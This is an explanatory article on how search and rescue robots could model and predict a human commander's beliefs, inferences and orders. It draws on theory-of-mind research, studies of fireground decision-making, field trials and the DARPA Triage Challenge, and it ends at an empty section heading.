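# How search and rescue robots predict what a human commander will think and do

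## Why the robot's best action depends on the commander's response

Rescue teams send search and rescue robots, such as crawlers and drones, into places too dangerous or too narrow for people. The robots work for a commander, who directs all or part of the rescue. The commander usually stands outside and knows only what robots and crews report. An operator drives or supervises the robot through an interface. On a small team, the operator and the commander can be the same person.

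Most of what a robot achieves inside a building depends on how the commander responds. For example, finding a blocked stairwell helps save people only if the commander sends the crew another way. A robot that can choose its route, reports or questions therefore needs to predict the commander's response. To do this, it needs a commander model, which represents the commander's beliefs, goals and ways of deciding.

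### Who commands, and what they know

In the United States, the chain of command follows the Incident Command System, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) describes as a standardised way to manage any kind of emergency on the scene. In the training example in FEMA's *Establish an ICS Structure*, a fire chief at first commands alone, working over the hood of a vehicle. As the incident grows and more people arrive, the chief can add levels of command. FEMA's *National Incident Management System* (2008) calls the leaders of these levels section chiefs, branch directors, and division or group supervisors, all under one incident commander.

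A specialised team brings its own chain of command. Public Safety Canada's *Canadian Urban Search and Rescue Team Standard* (2025) lists a task force leader, an operations team manager, a search team leader and technical search specialists, among others. When foreign teams arrive after an earthquake, the guidelines of INSARAG (2021), the United Nations network for urban search and rescue, provide for coordination bodies that link them with the affected country's emergency authority. A robot may therefore serve a search team leader who decides which room to search next, while someone several levels higher decides whether everybody leaves the site. The first commander may not be a specialist in collapsed buildings because, according to FireRescue1's *Building command for the incident that USAR teams will inherit* (2026), incidents that need specialised teams start as ordinary dispatches.

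After a collapse, the first commander needs a picture of the site. Firehouse's *Collapse Rescue 101* recommends sending a reconnaissance team to bring back the dimensions of the scene, a sketch and photographs, and notes that knowing the type of collapse helps the commander make assignments. From inside, a robot adds video, its position, the state of the passages and any sign of a victim. The commander sends the robot orders, such as to search a room, try the far side, wait or come back.

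Once the robot is indoors, it and the commander begin to have different information about the building. For example, the robot's camera shows a fallen ceiling, while the commander's floor plan predates the collapse. Radio links drop, and a busy commander misses messages. The commander also knows much that the robot does not, such as which crews are free, what another team found ten minutes ago and which part of the building matters most.

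### Four things to predict

Suppose a commander has sent a robot to the east stairwell of a partly collapsed block of flats to confirm that a crew on the third floor can get out that way. Rubble fills the stairwell, and on the way there the robot's microphone picks up tapping from a side corridor.

The commander probably believes the stairwell is open, because the plan shows it and nobody has reported otherwise. A crew's way out depends on this false belief, which is something the commander thinks is true but the robot has evidence against.

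Predicting what the commander will infer from a new event is harder, because the inference depends on what the commander already knows. On hearing "stairwell blocked", one commander will conclude that a single landing has collapsed, and another that the whole east side is failing.

The robot also has to predict what order the commander will give. A commander who thinks the east side is failing might pull the crew out through a window, send others to shore up the wall, or ask the robot for a second look. Knowing the commander's beliefs isn't enough to predict the order, because two commanders with identical beliefs can choose differently if they weigh the risk to the crew differently or trained differently.

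The commander also has to interpret what the robot does. If the robot turns towards the tapping, the commander sees a marker on a screen leave the ordered route. The commander could take this for initiative or for a fault, and will recall the robot if it seems to be a fault.

A small calculation with invented figures shows how much can hang on this last prediction. Suppose a recall costs five minutes, while explaining the detour beforehand costs one minute and always prevents the recall. If p is the probability that an unexplained detour leads to a recall, then silence costs 5p minutes on average, and the robot should explain first whenever p exceeds 0.2. Nothing about the rubble or the tapping enters into that comparison. More generally, the robot should pick the action *a* with the highest value of

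Σ P(r | a) · V(a, r),

where the sum runs over the commander's possible responses *r*, and V(a, r) is the value of the outcome when action *a* meets response *r*. Beliefs, inferences, orders and judgements of the robot all matter to it through the term P(r | a).

### Models of other minds

Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to explain and predict what others do by attributing beliefs, goals and intentions to them. A firefighter uses it when she sees a colleague heading for a blocked stairwell and realizes he doesn't know this.

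*AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues, 2017) sorts artificial agents by what they can model. A goal-based agent models the world and how its own actions change it. A "proactive" agent also models its teammates, including their goals, capabilities, preferences and knowledge. A "social" agent adds a model of what its teammates think of it. In a rescue, the proactive agent has a first-order model of what the commander believes about the world, such as that the stairwell is open. The social agent also has a second-order model of what the commander believes about the robot, such as that it is still on the ordered route or that it cannot climb over rubble. A commander's mistaken belief about the robot can harm the search as much as one about the building. For example, a commander who thinks the robot cannot climb will not send it upstairs, even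 if it is badly needed there.

Shared mental models are the compatible understandings that team members have of their task and of one another. Scheutz (2013), in *Computational Mechanisms for Mental Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, cites growing evidence that human teams with such models perform better, but adds that researchers know little about what the models contain, which an engineer would have to build. Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate a gap in shared understanding with an invented rescue scenario. Two searchers hear about a third area that needs searching, but both are busy, and each assumes the other will search it. A robot that tracks both searchers' situations can tell that neither is going to search the area, and searches it itself.

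Human-factors research usually follows the engineer Mica Endsley in dividing situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and projecting what comes next. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes a fire at a plastics factory that shows all three. Firefighters on the roof reported that a section of it felt spongy, and the commander went up and felt it himself (level 1). He concluded that the fire was larger than he had thought and was probably burning directly below (level 2). He ordered his men off, which makes sense only if he expected that the roof might give way (level 3). A robot's sensor reading gives the commander the first level, so to predict his order, the robot has to predict whether he will reach the third.

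### "Take a right"

A short exchange between two volunteers shows how people build and repair such models in ordinary talk. It comes from the recordings described in *The Indiana "Cooperative Remote Search Task" (CReST) Corpus* (Eberhard, Nicholson and colleagues, 2010), which were made partly to help design robots that take instructions from a human supervisor.

Seven pairs of young adults took part, none of them described as rescuers. One member of each pair, the director, sat in a different building with a map on a screen. The other, the searcher, walked through six connected offices and a hallway without a map, wearing a helmet with a camera and a telephone. They had only an audio link. The director had to guide the searcher to a cardboard box at the far end, where the searcher would collect blocks from blue boxes, and had to mark on the map eight green boxes that the searcher came across.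 The map deliberately showed three blue boxes that did not exist and left out one that did. After five minutes, the experimenter added another task and told the director to finish everything within three minutes. The pairs scored an average of 13 out of 24 points, ranging from 6 to 21.

In the passage that Scheutz analyses, the director, whom he calls the commander, sends the searcher through an open door and towards some steps, and tells her to "take a right" before the steps. She answers "Okay, right" and immediately reports green box number two on the steps. The commander repeats the number and location, she confirms them, and he marks the box. He then returns to the route, saying that if she is looking at the steps, she takes a right and there should be another open door. She asks, "So, don't actually go up the steps?" He tells her not to, and she sees the door.

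The searcher thought she was supposed to climb the steps, but the commander had meant her to turn before them. His first instruction had included the turn, and her "okay, right" sounded like agreement, so for several turns each was wrong about the other's intention and had no sign of it. She noticed the mismatch when his second "take a right" did not fit the goal she had ascribed to him, and he noticed it when she questioned him. Scheutz concludes from this that the searcher must have stored the supposed goal as a belief about the commander, separate from the facts about the building. If she had stored only "go up the steps" as her own next move, the new instruction would not have contradicted anything she believed about him.

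If a robot in her place had taken "towards the steps" to mean "up the steps" and moved without asking, it would have been climbing a staircase without its commander knowing.

### Rules for updating beliefs about a teammate

Scheutz turns the lesson into rules for a robot, written for an agent α with a set of beliefs Bel(α). The first covers perception. If α perceives object *o* at location *l* at time *t*, then α believes that it did so:

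Perceives(α, o, l, t) ⇒ B(α, Perceives(α, o, l, t)).

The same applies to everyone else on the team, so a robot that detects the searcher looking at a green box can record that the searcher knows about it.

The second covers speech. When α hears an utterance *u* in context *c*, it works out what follows from the meaning of *u* in that context and believes the results:

Heard(α, u) and meaning(u, c) ⇒ᵇ φ, therefore B(α, φ).

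The superscript *b* denotes a bound on inference, because drawing every consequence of a set of beliefs is usually not feasible, especially in real time. Under a matching rule, α believes whatever it says. If a new proposition contradicts an old belief, α deletes the old one, just as the searcher dropped her goal of climbing the steps. Finally, α applies the same rules to everyone else who heard the utterance to update its model of what each of them believes.

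Two further rules determine what α should say. One collects propositions that would answer something a teammate wants to know. The other collects corrections. A proposition ψ is a correction if α believes ψ, some teammate β believes φ, and ψ implies that φ is false. In the stairwell example, ψ is "rubble fills the east stairwell" and φ is "the crew can leave by the east stairwell". The printed formula lists φ instead of ψ among α's beliefs, which looks like a mistake, since α would then share the error it is supposed to correct.

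These rules assume that teammates cooperate and do not deceive, so what they say is true at least from their own point of view. That is reasonable in a rescue, but a sincere commander with an old floor plan can still be wrong. Suppose the robot sees rubble blocking a stairwell, and the commander then mentions that the stairwell is open. Taken literally, the rule for speech requires the robot to delete its own observation because the newer statement contradicts it. The robot then shares the commander's false belief, so it sees nothing to correct. A working system would have to weigh who had the better evidence, which these rules do not do.

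The rule that hearing leads to believing failed at the same plastics factory. The commander did not know that a much larger wing stood behind the two-storey section he could see. A captain on the roof reported that the fire there was getting out of control and the roof was becoming dangerous. The captain had little experience of working with this commander and felt that he was giving the report less credence than it deserved. Against usual procedure, the captain climbed down and repeated the report face to face to force the commander to reconsider. A robot that followed the rule would have recorded after the first message that the commander knew about the roof, and gone on to something else.

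The correction rule also picks out every false belief, including those about rooms that nobody will enter. If the robot corrected them all, the one message that matters would be hard to notice. Scheutz says that the robot needs some measure of relevance, and that how to compute it is an open question. Chakraborti and colleagues also recommend sharing only necessary information, because people can take in only so much. One workable test, which follows from the sum given earlier, is for the robot to compare the order that the commander would give with the false belief and without it, and to speak up if the difference is worth the interruption. To do this, the robot must predict the commander's decisions as well as beliefs.

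Scheutz reports that the rules ran in a robot architecture and were tested in simple interactions, but that nobody had yet evaluated them thoroughly with naive subjects.

### How fireground commanders decide

In the best-known study of how such orders come about, Klein and colleagues interviewed 26 fire officers from seven departments for the US Army Research Institute in 1985. The officers had 23 years of experience on average, and all had at least 12. The interviews covered 32 incidents (29 fires, two rescues and one gas leak). The researchers asked for incidents that had been challenging or unusual.

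Each interview took about two hours. The officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewer then went back over it to build a timeline, and asked at each decision point what the officer had known, what other options there had been and why he had chosen as he did. A decision point was any moment when the officer could have acted differently, whether or not he had noticed. Often he had not noticed any alternatives, so the interviewers had to suggest options that a novice might have tried.

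They had expected officers under pressure to narrow the field to two options and compare those. Even this turned out to credit them with too much comparison:

| How the officer reached the decision | Decision points | Share of 156 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation as a familiar type, or in three cases as like one remembered incident | 127 | 81% |
| Compared two or more options | 18 | 12% |
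| Worked out a new option for an unfamiliar situation | 11 | 7% |

The officers estimated that 78% of the decisions took less than a minute. When they did compare options, the comparison was minimal. One commander had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away, and chose between the remains of the staircase and a hand ladder based only on safety.

The researchers built the recognition-primed decision model from these accounts. In the model, the commander recognises a type of situation from the cues at the scene, their likely causes and the current goals. The commander associates that type with expectations about what should happen next and a queue of actions, the most typical first. The commander tests the first action, often by imagining how it would go, and then carries it out, adjusts it or rejects it. The commander considers the next action in the queue only after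 rejecting the one before it.

In a rescue below a highway overpass, the commander worked through the queue of options one at a time. A semi-conscious woman hung face down on the supports of a road sign while two firefighters held her arms and legs. The commander first thought of the standard harness, imagined fitting it from the front, and rejected it because turning her would endanger everyone. He rejected a second standard device, a rescue strap, for the same reason, then tried to think of another way to use it and found none simple enough. Next he thought of a ladder belt, which firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders and which fastens from behind, and he ordered one. All of this took less than a minute. The belt was too big for her, and she slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. He realized only afterwards that a plain rope tied to her wrists would have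 worked. Ropes had gone out of fashion as rescue tools, and he had never considered using one.

These figures come from memories, some of them more than five years old, and people do not always know how they decided. The researchers did not formally check whether two coders would classify a decision the same way. In the study's favour, the interviewers first probed for a rational comparison of options and accepted another description only when they could not get one. The study also focused on difficult incidents, which should have produced more deliberation than usual. Klein and colleagues offer the model as a source of hypotheses, not as proven. They studied how the officers made decisions and did not grade the quality of those decisions.

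The model has since been used in training. The US National Fire Academy applies it in *Command and Control of Incident Operations*, a one-week course for officers from small and volunteer departments. Some commanders whose decisions a robot might have to predict will therefore have been trained to decide this way.

### The trouble with an optimal commander

An easy way to predict a person is to give planning software the person's goal and beliefs, have it compute the best plan, and assume that the person will follow it. This may work well enough in a familiar situation. According to Gary Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, the model's most critical claim is that experience makes the first option that comes to mind a plausible one. Where the typical action is also the best one, predicting either gives the same order.

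The two models predict different choices when the best action is unusual. An optimal commander chooses the highest-value option of all that exist. A recognition-primed commander takes the first option in the queue that passes the test, and so never chooses one outside the queue, whatever its value. At the overpass, a planner that compared every piece of equipment on the truck might well have predicted the rope.

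Worse, the robot could learn the wrong lesson from its mistake. Suppose it assumes that the commander always chooses the best option given what he wants and believes. When he doesn't choose the rope, the robot has to conclude that he thinks ropes are unsafe or believes there is none on the truck. It can't conclude that he never thought of the rope, which is the true explanation. The robot's model is misspecified, meaning that its assumptions exclude how the person really decides, and more observations of the same kind may not correct it. A robot that acted on the false conclusion would not mention the rope, even though mentioning it would have been the most useful thing it could do.

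A better commander model would contain the types of situation that the commander recognises and the cues that lead to each. It would then predict sudden changes of plan that a small shift in costs would not explain. Klein and colleagues describe an apartment fire where the commander found flames in a laundry chute and sent a hose to the second floor to hit the fire from above. Then he saw smoke coming from the eaves at the front. He realised that the fire had run up the chute and along the fourth-floor hall, so he called a second alarm and switched from fighting the fire to getting people out. His crews now had to keep the front stairs clear, which had hardly mattered before. A robot that knew what smoke at the eaves meant to him would have foreseen the new order, and would have had reason to report the smoke at once, before its other observations.

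Klein and colleagues similarly hypothesised that people under time pressure will ignore decision aids that offer options, or do worse with them, and will do better with aids that improve their grasp of the situation. This suggests that a robot should report "smoke at the eaves" rather than "recommend evacuation". The overpass case fits the hypothesis poorly, since what that commander lacked was an option.

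One fire in the study went quite differently from the rest, and it may be the most like a major building collapse. An oil tank at a pumping station ruptured and caught fire in midwinter, and companies from six small towns arrived with nobody clearly in charge. None of them had seen anything like it. They argued over options for two days, spent a third day only planning, and needed a week and outside consultants to contain the fire. This fire accounts for 8 of the 18 decisions in which anyone compared options. Experienced officers had no familiar type of fire to match it to, so they deliberated slowly, as novices do. One of them said "our heads were like stone." A local fire chief at the first building collapse of a career could be in the same position. The robot would then have to predict whether its commander recognises the situation before it could predict what the commander will do.

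## Robots at real disasters and in field exercises, 2001 to 2026

Accounts of robots at disasters and in exercises describe what people failed to understand about the robots much more than what the robots predicted about people. In most cases a person drove the robot by remote control (teleoperation), so the robot made no choices that required a model of the commander. The accounts are still useful to anyone building such a model, because they record how commanders and operators react when a robot does something unexpected.

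### New York and Miami

Rescue teams used robots at the World Trade Center from 11 September to 2 October 2001 to search for victims and help assess the foundations. This was the first opportunity to study people and robots working together in a real rescue. Casper and Murphy (2003) analysed the data in *Human-robot interactions during the robot-assisted urban search and rescue response* and reported 17 findings, including how the conditions affected the work and which skills the people and robots showed or needed. Because this was a real rescue, nobody could repeat a search with a different display or a better-briefed operator to see what had caused a mistake.

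*Moonlight in Miami* (Burke, Murphy and colleagues, 2004) followed operators who drove robots during a 16-hour disaster drill, and coded what the operators and their teammates said to each other. *How Could We Model Cohesiveness in Team Social Fabric in Human-Robot Teams* (Kruijff, 2012) lists seven functions of statements in that coding scheme: asking for information, reporting on the robot or the surroundings, making an earlier statement more precise, confirming an earlier statement, expressing doubt or disorientation, offering other information, and planning.

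The operators spent more time assessing the state of the robot and its surroundings than driving. They had trouble fitting the robot's view into their understanding of the site, so they questioned teammates who were there. A camera near the floor may clearly show a gap between two slabs but not which side of the building the gap is on.

These results concern the human's model of the robot and the site. The robots had no model of their operators, since they only carried out steering commands. But the coding scheme suggests where a robot could get evidence for such a model. When an operator asks which way the robot is facing, he reveals that he doesn't know, and a robot that followed the conversation could record that directly.

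### Three trials with European fire services

In 2011, the EU-funded project NIFTi ran trials with the Dortmund fire department and Italy's Vigili del Fuoco (Kruijff, Janíček and colleagues, *Experience in System Design for Human-Robot Teaming in Urban Search & Rescue*). Firefighters helped set the project's requirements, design the scenarios and test the robots.

In January, professional first responders in Dortmund drove robots through a large garage containing crashed cars, a motorcycle and debris. Three of them tried a 15-minute search with the project's main robot, and two of those runs ended early, after 10 and 13 minutes. The drivers spent about half their time navigating and about a third of the remaining time looking for a way through. Their sketch maps placed most objects within a metre of their true position, although the researchers worried that such busy drivers would understand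 the site poorly.

That is hard to reconcile with Miami, where operators struggled to place what the robot saw. Three drivers in one garage are too few to settle the question, and a garage is easier to picture than a collapsed building. The researchers found it hard to explain why people who knew their surroundings so well had so much trouble driving.

The drivers also said the video was good enough even when it refreshed fewer than eight times a second, which the researchers considered too slow for safe driving. A robot that relied on its operator to report whether the video was good enough could therefore have driven into something.

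The July exercise used a larger team. In 45-minute missions, a mission commander, a ground-robot operator and a specialist who watched the drone's video worked at a remote control post, while a drone pilot and two safety directors stayed within sight of the robots. One mission was set in a multi-storey residential building that was supposedly on fire. People operated all the robots, so the researchers could study how the humans coordinated before adding an autonomous robot.

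Most of the radio traffic the researchers describe was about where things were and what someone was about to do, such as look under the staircase at the end of the corridor. The commander mostly relayed the state of the site, while the ground-robot operator announced the robot's next moves. When the commander wanted the drone somewhere, the pilot was told where to fly it and why. In the most effective teams, the commander took the lead. Teams with loosely defined roles managed well enough in calm conditions, but under stress their members received orders from several people at once and lost their shared understanding of the site.

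The safety directors knew the most about the robots' surroundings, but the rules of the exercise barred them from describing those surroundings except to prevent damage, so the people at the control post often relied on their own judgement. A robot that predicts a commander's beliefs has to account for such rules, because a teammate may know that a passage is blocked and not tell the commander.

### Five metres into the tunnel

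In December the researchers tried a ground robot that could navigate by itself. They staged an accident in a real tunnel at the Vigili del Fuoco's training area in Montelibretti, with wrecked vehicles, barrels, pallets and smoke in a space 25 metres long and 10 metres wide. Kruijff reports that seven people served as ground-robot operator, one per run, and that each run lasted about 45 minutes.

The operator and the mission commander sat in a command post away from the tunnel, with several screens of maps and camera views. The commander also took over watching the drone's video and relayed messages by radio to the drone's pilot in the field.

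The operator could send the robot to a point on the map or to a landmark, and the robot planned the route and drove there. It also spoke to report observations, say whether it could carry out an action, and announce when it was starting one. A person secretly did the speech recognition, so software errors in recognising commands could not have spoiled the results.

The researchers had expected the robot's autonomy to free the operator to look around. Every operator used it at first, sending the robot from point to point. About five metres in, the route became harder and many more objects came into view, and every operator took back control. They gave short commands such as "go left" or drove the robot by hand.

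Kruijff and colleagues offer an explanation based on the human's model of the robot. The robot too often failed at an action or broke it off without adequately explaining why. Someone watching a screen in a command post may not be able to tell whether a robot that has stopped in smoke is planning, blocked or broken, and each calls for a different response. The researchers conclude that operators need to know what information the robot has, what it is doing and why, what it plans to do next and, above all, why it cannot do something. Operators who don't know what to expect from a robot will keep control of it, however capable it is.

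The researchers also mention a simpler explanation. The robot's navigation was slow and sometimes failed, so the operators may have understood it well and decided that they could do better. In that case, clearer explanations from the robot would only have made them lose confidence in it sooner. The trial can't separate the two explanations, because no operator worked with a robot that was just as unreliable but explained itself well. However, Kruijff reports that stress and frustration came partly from technical failures and to a significant degree from things being unclear, and that operators took control as soon as something was unclear. He also notes that the operators rated their workload as average, while other observations pointed to stress. The team planned further trials to compare the effects of failures and poor explanations, again with a hidden person controlling part of the system.

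Under either explanation, the robot did not predict that the operator would take over. In the sum given earlier, the probability of a takeover, given that the robot drove on into the wreckage without explaining itself, was close to 1 in this small group. A robot that expected this could have stopped at the edge of the wreckage, said which routes it could manage, and offered the operator the controls for the rest. It would need a second-order model to do this, because the operator's decision depends on what the operator believes about the robot's abilities.

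### Murphy's law of autonomy

Kruijff and colleagues connect the tunnel results with what Woods, Tittle and colleagues (2004) called "(Robin) Murphy's Law", after the rescue roboticist who co-wrote the World Trade Center study. According to this law, any robot in the field will be less autonomous than its designers intended, and this will create or worsen a shortage of ways for it to coordinate with the people who have to solve the problem.

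Suppose engineers design an interface for a robot that they expect to cross a tunnel alone. They give the operator only a map and a way to choose a destination. If the robot then gets stuck between two cars, the operator must take over at the hardest point of the route, with little idea of what the robot has already tried. If the engineers had assumed from the start that the robot would need help, they would have given the operator more information.

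A model of the commander would presumably fall short in the field as well. If a robot skips a report because it wrongly predicts that the commander already knows the information, he has no way to notice the omission. Applying the law to prediction suggests that the robot should show the commander what it assumes he knows, at least where a crew's safety depends on that knowledge.

### What the NIFTi robots knew about people

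The NIFTi project also did some work on the robot's model of the human, but none of the three trials tested whether a robot could predict a commander's beliefs or next order.

The most concrete piece of work concerned what an operator means by an instruction. When told to "go to the car", the NIFTi robot combined general knowledge about cars with its map to find areas where it could do something useful, such as look in through a window. It then went to one of those areas rather than heading for the middle of the car, as a literal reading would require. The researchers chose this method because firefighters exploring an accident moved between such places, both on foot and when driving a robot. The robot was in effect predicting the operator's purpose from the habits of firefighters in general. It would have gone to the wrong position if the operator wanted it by the car for another reason,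 such as relaying a radio signal.

The researchers also collected over 12 hours of radio traffic in July and labeled it by speaker and by how stressed each speaker seemed. Kruijff reports that software could then detect variations in stress from the voice in real time, with 74% of its classifications correct. Whether 74% is good depends on how often people were stressed. If they sounded calm three-quarters of the time, a program that always answered "calm" would do slightly better. The researchers wanted to use estimates of stress and workload to decide what the robot should say, when and how. Such estimates might help a robot predict that the commander is likely to miss a message, but they don't show what he believes.

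Kruijff also proposed that a robot should represent the roles in its team. He defines a role as a tuple of four parts:

(PossibleActors, Functions, Relations, Viewpoints).

The first part of a role lists who can fill it. The functions are the seven kinds of statement from the Miami scheme plus five new ones for selecting, carrying out, ordering, intervening in and proposing an action. Each function has limits on how independently the actor may perform it and conditions under which the actor can no longer perform it properly. Relations link the role to others, and viewpoints describe how its holder sees the situation, either directly or through something like a camera. A role also specifies whose orders its holder accepts and who should be told about a failure.

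In the earlier example of the blocked stairwell, such a model would let the robot determine that the search team leader needs to know about the blockage and sees the stairwell only through the robot's camera. It would not let the robot predict what the leader will infer from the blockage. Kruijff presents his proposal as an outline, and wrote in 2012 that no fully functional model of human-robot teaming existed yet.

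### The DARPA Triage Challenge

By 2026, robots could do much more on their own. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had spent three years running a competition in triage, the sorting of casualties by how urgently they need treatment. Teams sent drones and ground robots into simulated disasters with actors and manikins as casualties.

In the 2025 round, teams earned points for each part of an injury that they identified correctly and lost points for wrong reports. A team called DART came first with 728 points and the University of Maryland's RoboScout came second with 630, according to DARPA's *Systems Competition*. The two scenarios were an air crash by day and an attack on a convoy at night, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD’s Team RoboScout Delivers Again*.

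For the final in November 2026, DARPA added medics to the score. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) set out four separate tests of finding and assessing casualties, after which the four best teams could qualify for courses where medics worked with the robots. In these courses the drones went in first, followed by the medics and ground robots, and the medics used an interface that the team had built. The score had five parts:

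| Weight | What counts |
|---|---|
| 25% | Machines locate casualties quickly and accurately |
| 25% | Machines assign them to triage categories quickly and accurately |
| 20% | Medics treat severely injured casualties in time |
| 15% | Evacuation priorities are accurate after assessment and treatment |
| 15% | The team identifies the right casualties for the first evacuation vehicles |

Only the 20% of the score for treatment depends directly on where the medics choose to go. A team could in principle earn the first half without a medic looking at the tablet.

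DARPA also barred team members from marking a casualty in an image, choosing when to take a photograph, or confirming or rejecting a category that the software proposed. Teams whose machines operated autonomously for at least 60% of a run earned a 15-point bonus. DARPA measured this by drawing a boundary four feet around the base-station tables and counting the time that anyone spent inside it as teleoperation, with a minimum of one second per entry.

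The operators' restraint in the final is evidence that the robots could manage alone, but it does not prove that the problem in the tunnel has gone away. In Montelibretti, operators could take control whenever they liked, so their choice showed how far they were willing to rely on the robot. In the final, a team could lose its bonus by taking control, and the operators belonged to the team that had entered the robots. A fire officer who had never seen the robots before might not let them work alone.

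### From the drone to the medic's tablet

Before the final, RoboScout gave a demonstration at a rescue training site in Virginia (Tucker, 2026). The scene was a pile-up of 13 vehicles with about two dozen casualties, most of them played by volunteers. Two drones and three four-legged robots searched it for ten minutes before two medics went in.

The robots found the casualties and photographed them. The legged robots used colour and thermal cameras, radar and microphones to measure heart rate, alertness and breathing, and to look for bleeding and amputations. One also used a language model to talk to casualties. It asked a casualty to move his or her arms, took pictures and then moved on to the next.

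The readings went to software that the team calls Triage AI. Derek Paley, who leads RoboScout, told Herschbach (2026) that the software combines historical data with live observations to infer a casualty's condition, including aspects that no sensor can observe directly. From this, he said, it infers the casualty's triage category and evacuation priority.

The results appeared on the medics' tablets as numbered pins on a map. Red pins marked urgent casualties, yellow pins less urgent ones and black pins the dead. One of the medics, James Martin, watched from the edge of the course as the first pin appeared, yellow and without pictures. Then a red pin appeared for a casualty with heavy bleeding and trouble breathing. Martin told his partner to go to number 22 while he went to number 1, and they ran in.

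Triage AI models the casualties. DARPA lists the tasks for triage software as locating people, identifying casualties, assessing their health and categorising them. Neither Tucker nor Herschbach mentions a model of the medics or of a commander. RoboScout may well have one, since news articles leave out most of what a system's software does, but nothing in these accounts requires one, and the medics divided the casualties between themselves by talking.

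Predicting the medic's movements from the coloured pins means assuming he will go to red casualties before yellow ones. That assumption is reasonable and mostly held in the demonstration, where the medics turned to less serious injuries later on. At one point, though, Martin shouted to his partner to take a yellow casualty while he took a red one. If another red casualty was still waiting, a robot relying on the colours would have wrongly predicted where his partner was going.

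Such predictions would be useful because the robots can keep working after the medics arrive. A robot that predicted the medics were about to reach numbers 1 and 22 could recheck someone they would not reach for several minutes. It could also avoid falsely promising casualties that help would come soon. Before it moved on, the talking robot told the casualty that a medic would be there soon, but Tucker does not describe anything the robot could have based that prediction on. If the casualty's pin turned yellow and the medics spent their time on the red ones, the casualty might wait a long time.

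Martin called the ability to assess casualties from a distance, with live pictures, "game-changing". He had been preparing a tourniquet for one casualty's severed arm when blood burst from her thigh. In a real accident, a medic who has read "amputation" on a tablet might also assume he knows the main injury. To word its report well, the software would have to predict what the medic will stop looking for after reading it.

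RoboScout won the final and its top prize of $1.5 million on 13 November, after scenarios that included a military compound, a neighbourhood hit by a tornado and an attack on critical infrastructure. According to Herschbach, the team came from behind to narrowly beat DART, the research organisation Battelle's entry. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said afterwards that the event had decisively proven the superiority of human-machine teams. The contest showed that some teams helped medics more than others, but none of the five parts of the score measures how many casualties the same medics save without robots. DARPA would need that figure to show how much the robots helped overall.

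### Robots that firefighters drive themselves

Fire departments have been more cautious about using robots. Petrillo explains in *Fire Departments Adopt Robotic Technologies for Their Operations* that police have used ground robots for decades, but manufacturers were slow to develop them for firefighting. Some fire departments now use tracked and four-legged robots to fight fires, scout buildings and handle hazardous materials. New York's fire department has two four-legged Spot robots, one with cameras and a sensor and the other with an arm.

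The Los Angeles Fire Department (LAFD) has used a tracked firefighting vehicle, the Thermite RS3, since October 2020. It can pump 2,500 gallons (about 9,500 litres) of water a minute. An operator drives it with a controller that shows high-definition video from the vehicle (LAFD, 2020). Firehouse's *Firefighting Robots* (2026) reports that the department considers it most valuable for fighting fires from positions where a crew might not survive.

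With a robot like this, the operator does all the predicting. If the commander radios for water on the loading dock, the operator works out which dock he means, whether he knows its door is shut, and whether he would want to be told before the water starts. The robot needs none of this knowledge and cannot act on a wrong guess about the commander.

Scientific American's *Firefighting Robots Go Autonomous* contrasts the Los Angeles machine with a student-built robot that won an international robotics challenge in 2020. The students' robot scans the walls with its arm, finds a heat source, aims its nozzle and sprays water on it without anyone steering. One of the project's leaders estimates that such a robot could cost $40,000 to $50,000, or as little as $10,000. Before spraying water in a burning building, however, it would need to determine whether the commander had just sent a crew in from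 the other side.

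## Predicting which medical kit the commander will take

A robot can sometimes predict a commander's next move from her goals and beliefs, without seeing or hearing her. *Coordination in Human-Robot Teams Using Mental Modeling and Plan Recognition* (Talamadupula, Briggs and colleagues, 2014) showed how to do this with ordinary planning software.

In the example, a building has a long hallway with rooms 1 and 2 at one end and rooms 3, 4 and 5 at the other. The robot knows of two medical kits, one in room 2 and one in room 4. A colleague tells it that commander X is going to perform triage in room 5, then asks it to bring a medical kit to room 1. Commander X is in room 3, also needs a kit, and never speaks to the robot. If both go for the same kit, one of them makes the trip for nothing, so the robot has to predict which kit she will take and fetch the other.

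### From beliefs to a predicted plan

The robot stores its beliefs in a notation close to that of Scheutz's rules, with bel(α, φ) for a belief and goal(α, φ, P) for α's goal of bringing about φ with priority P. To take the commander's point of view, the robot collects everything it thinks she believes:

Bel_α = {φ | bel(α, φ) ∈ Bel_self}.

For commander X, the set contains three statements: one kit is in room 2, the other is in room 4, and she herself is in room 3. Her set of goals is empty at first. When the colleague mentions triage, the robot's language software adds the goal of triage in room 5. (The printed goal names room 1, which must be a slip, because the colleague's message and the resulting plan both concern room 5.)

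The robot then passes both sets to a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. The commander's supposed beliefs are the starting state. The planner also needs a list of possible actions, with the conditions and effects of each. Talamadupula and colleagues use the same list for the robot and the commander, so they assume the robot knows exactly what she can do.

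The planner returns a seven-step plan in which the commander leaves room 3, goes along the hallway to room 4, picks up the kit there, takes it to room 5 and performs triage. The robot uses this plan only as a prediction. It runs the planner separately on its own tasks and follows that plan. It infers that the kit in room 4 will probably be gone, so it goes for the one in room 2. The researchers also ran a similar case on a PR2, a two-armed robot on wheels, and typed in the spoken messages.

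### A kit the commander has not heard about

In a second version of the story, there is only one kit at first, in room 2. The colleague tells the robot that he has just put a new one in room 4, then gives it the same two messages as before. Commander X has probably not heard about the new kit.

The robot now believes that there is a kit in room 4, but it does not assume that the commander believes this too. The planner's starting state therefore includes only the kit in room 2, and the predicted plan takes her there, to the far end of the hallway. The robot should take the kit in room 4. If it had assumed that she knew everything it knew, it would have gone to room 2 and found her there.

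The prediction is right, but the commander and the robot still travel much farther than necessary. The commander goes all the way to room 2 and back to room 5, while the robot carries the other kit from room 4 to room 1. Each ends up with the kit that was closer to the other's destination. If the robot told her about the new kit, she could pick it up near room 5, and the robot could use the one near room 1. In the example, the robot uses the prediction only to avoid a clash. Scheutz, a co-author, had already proposed the correction rule that would identify her false belief as one the robot should correct.

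The prediction also depends on the robot being right about who has heard what. If the colleague met commander X in the hallway and told her about the new kit, she and the robot will both go to room 4. Shekhar et al. (2024) have since built a planning framework that separates what a robot and a person experience together from what the person experiences alone. When the two meet again, the robot updates its estimate of the person's beliefs, including any false ones.

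### Ninety cases without a person

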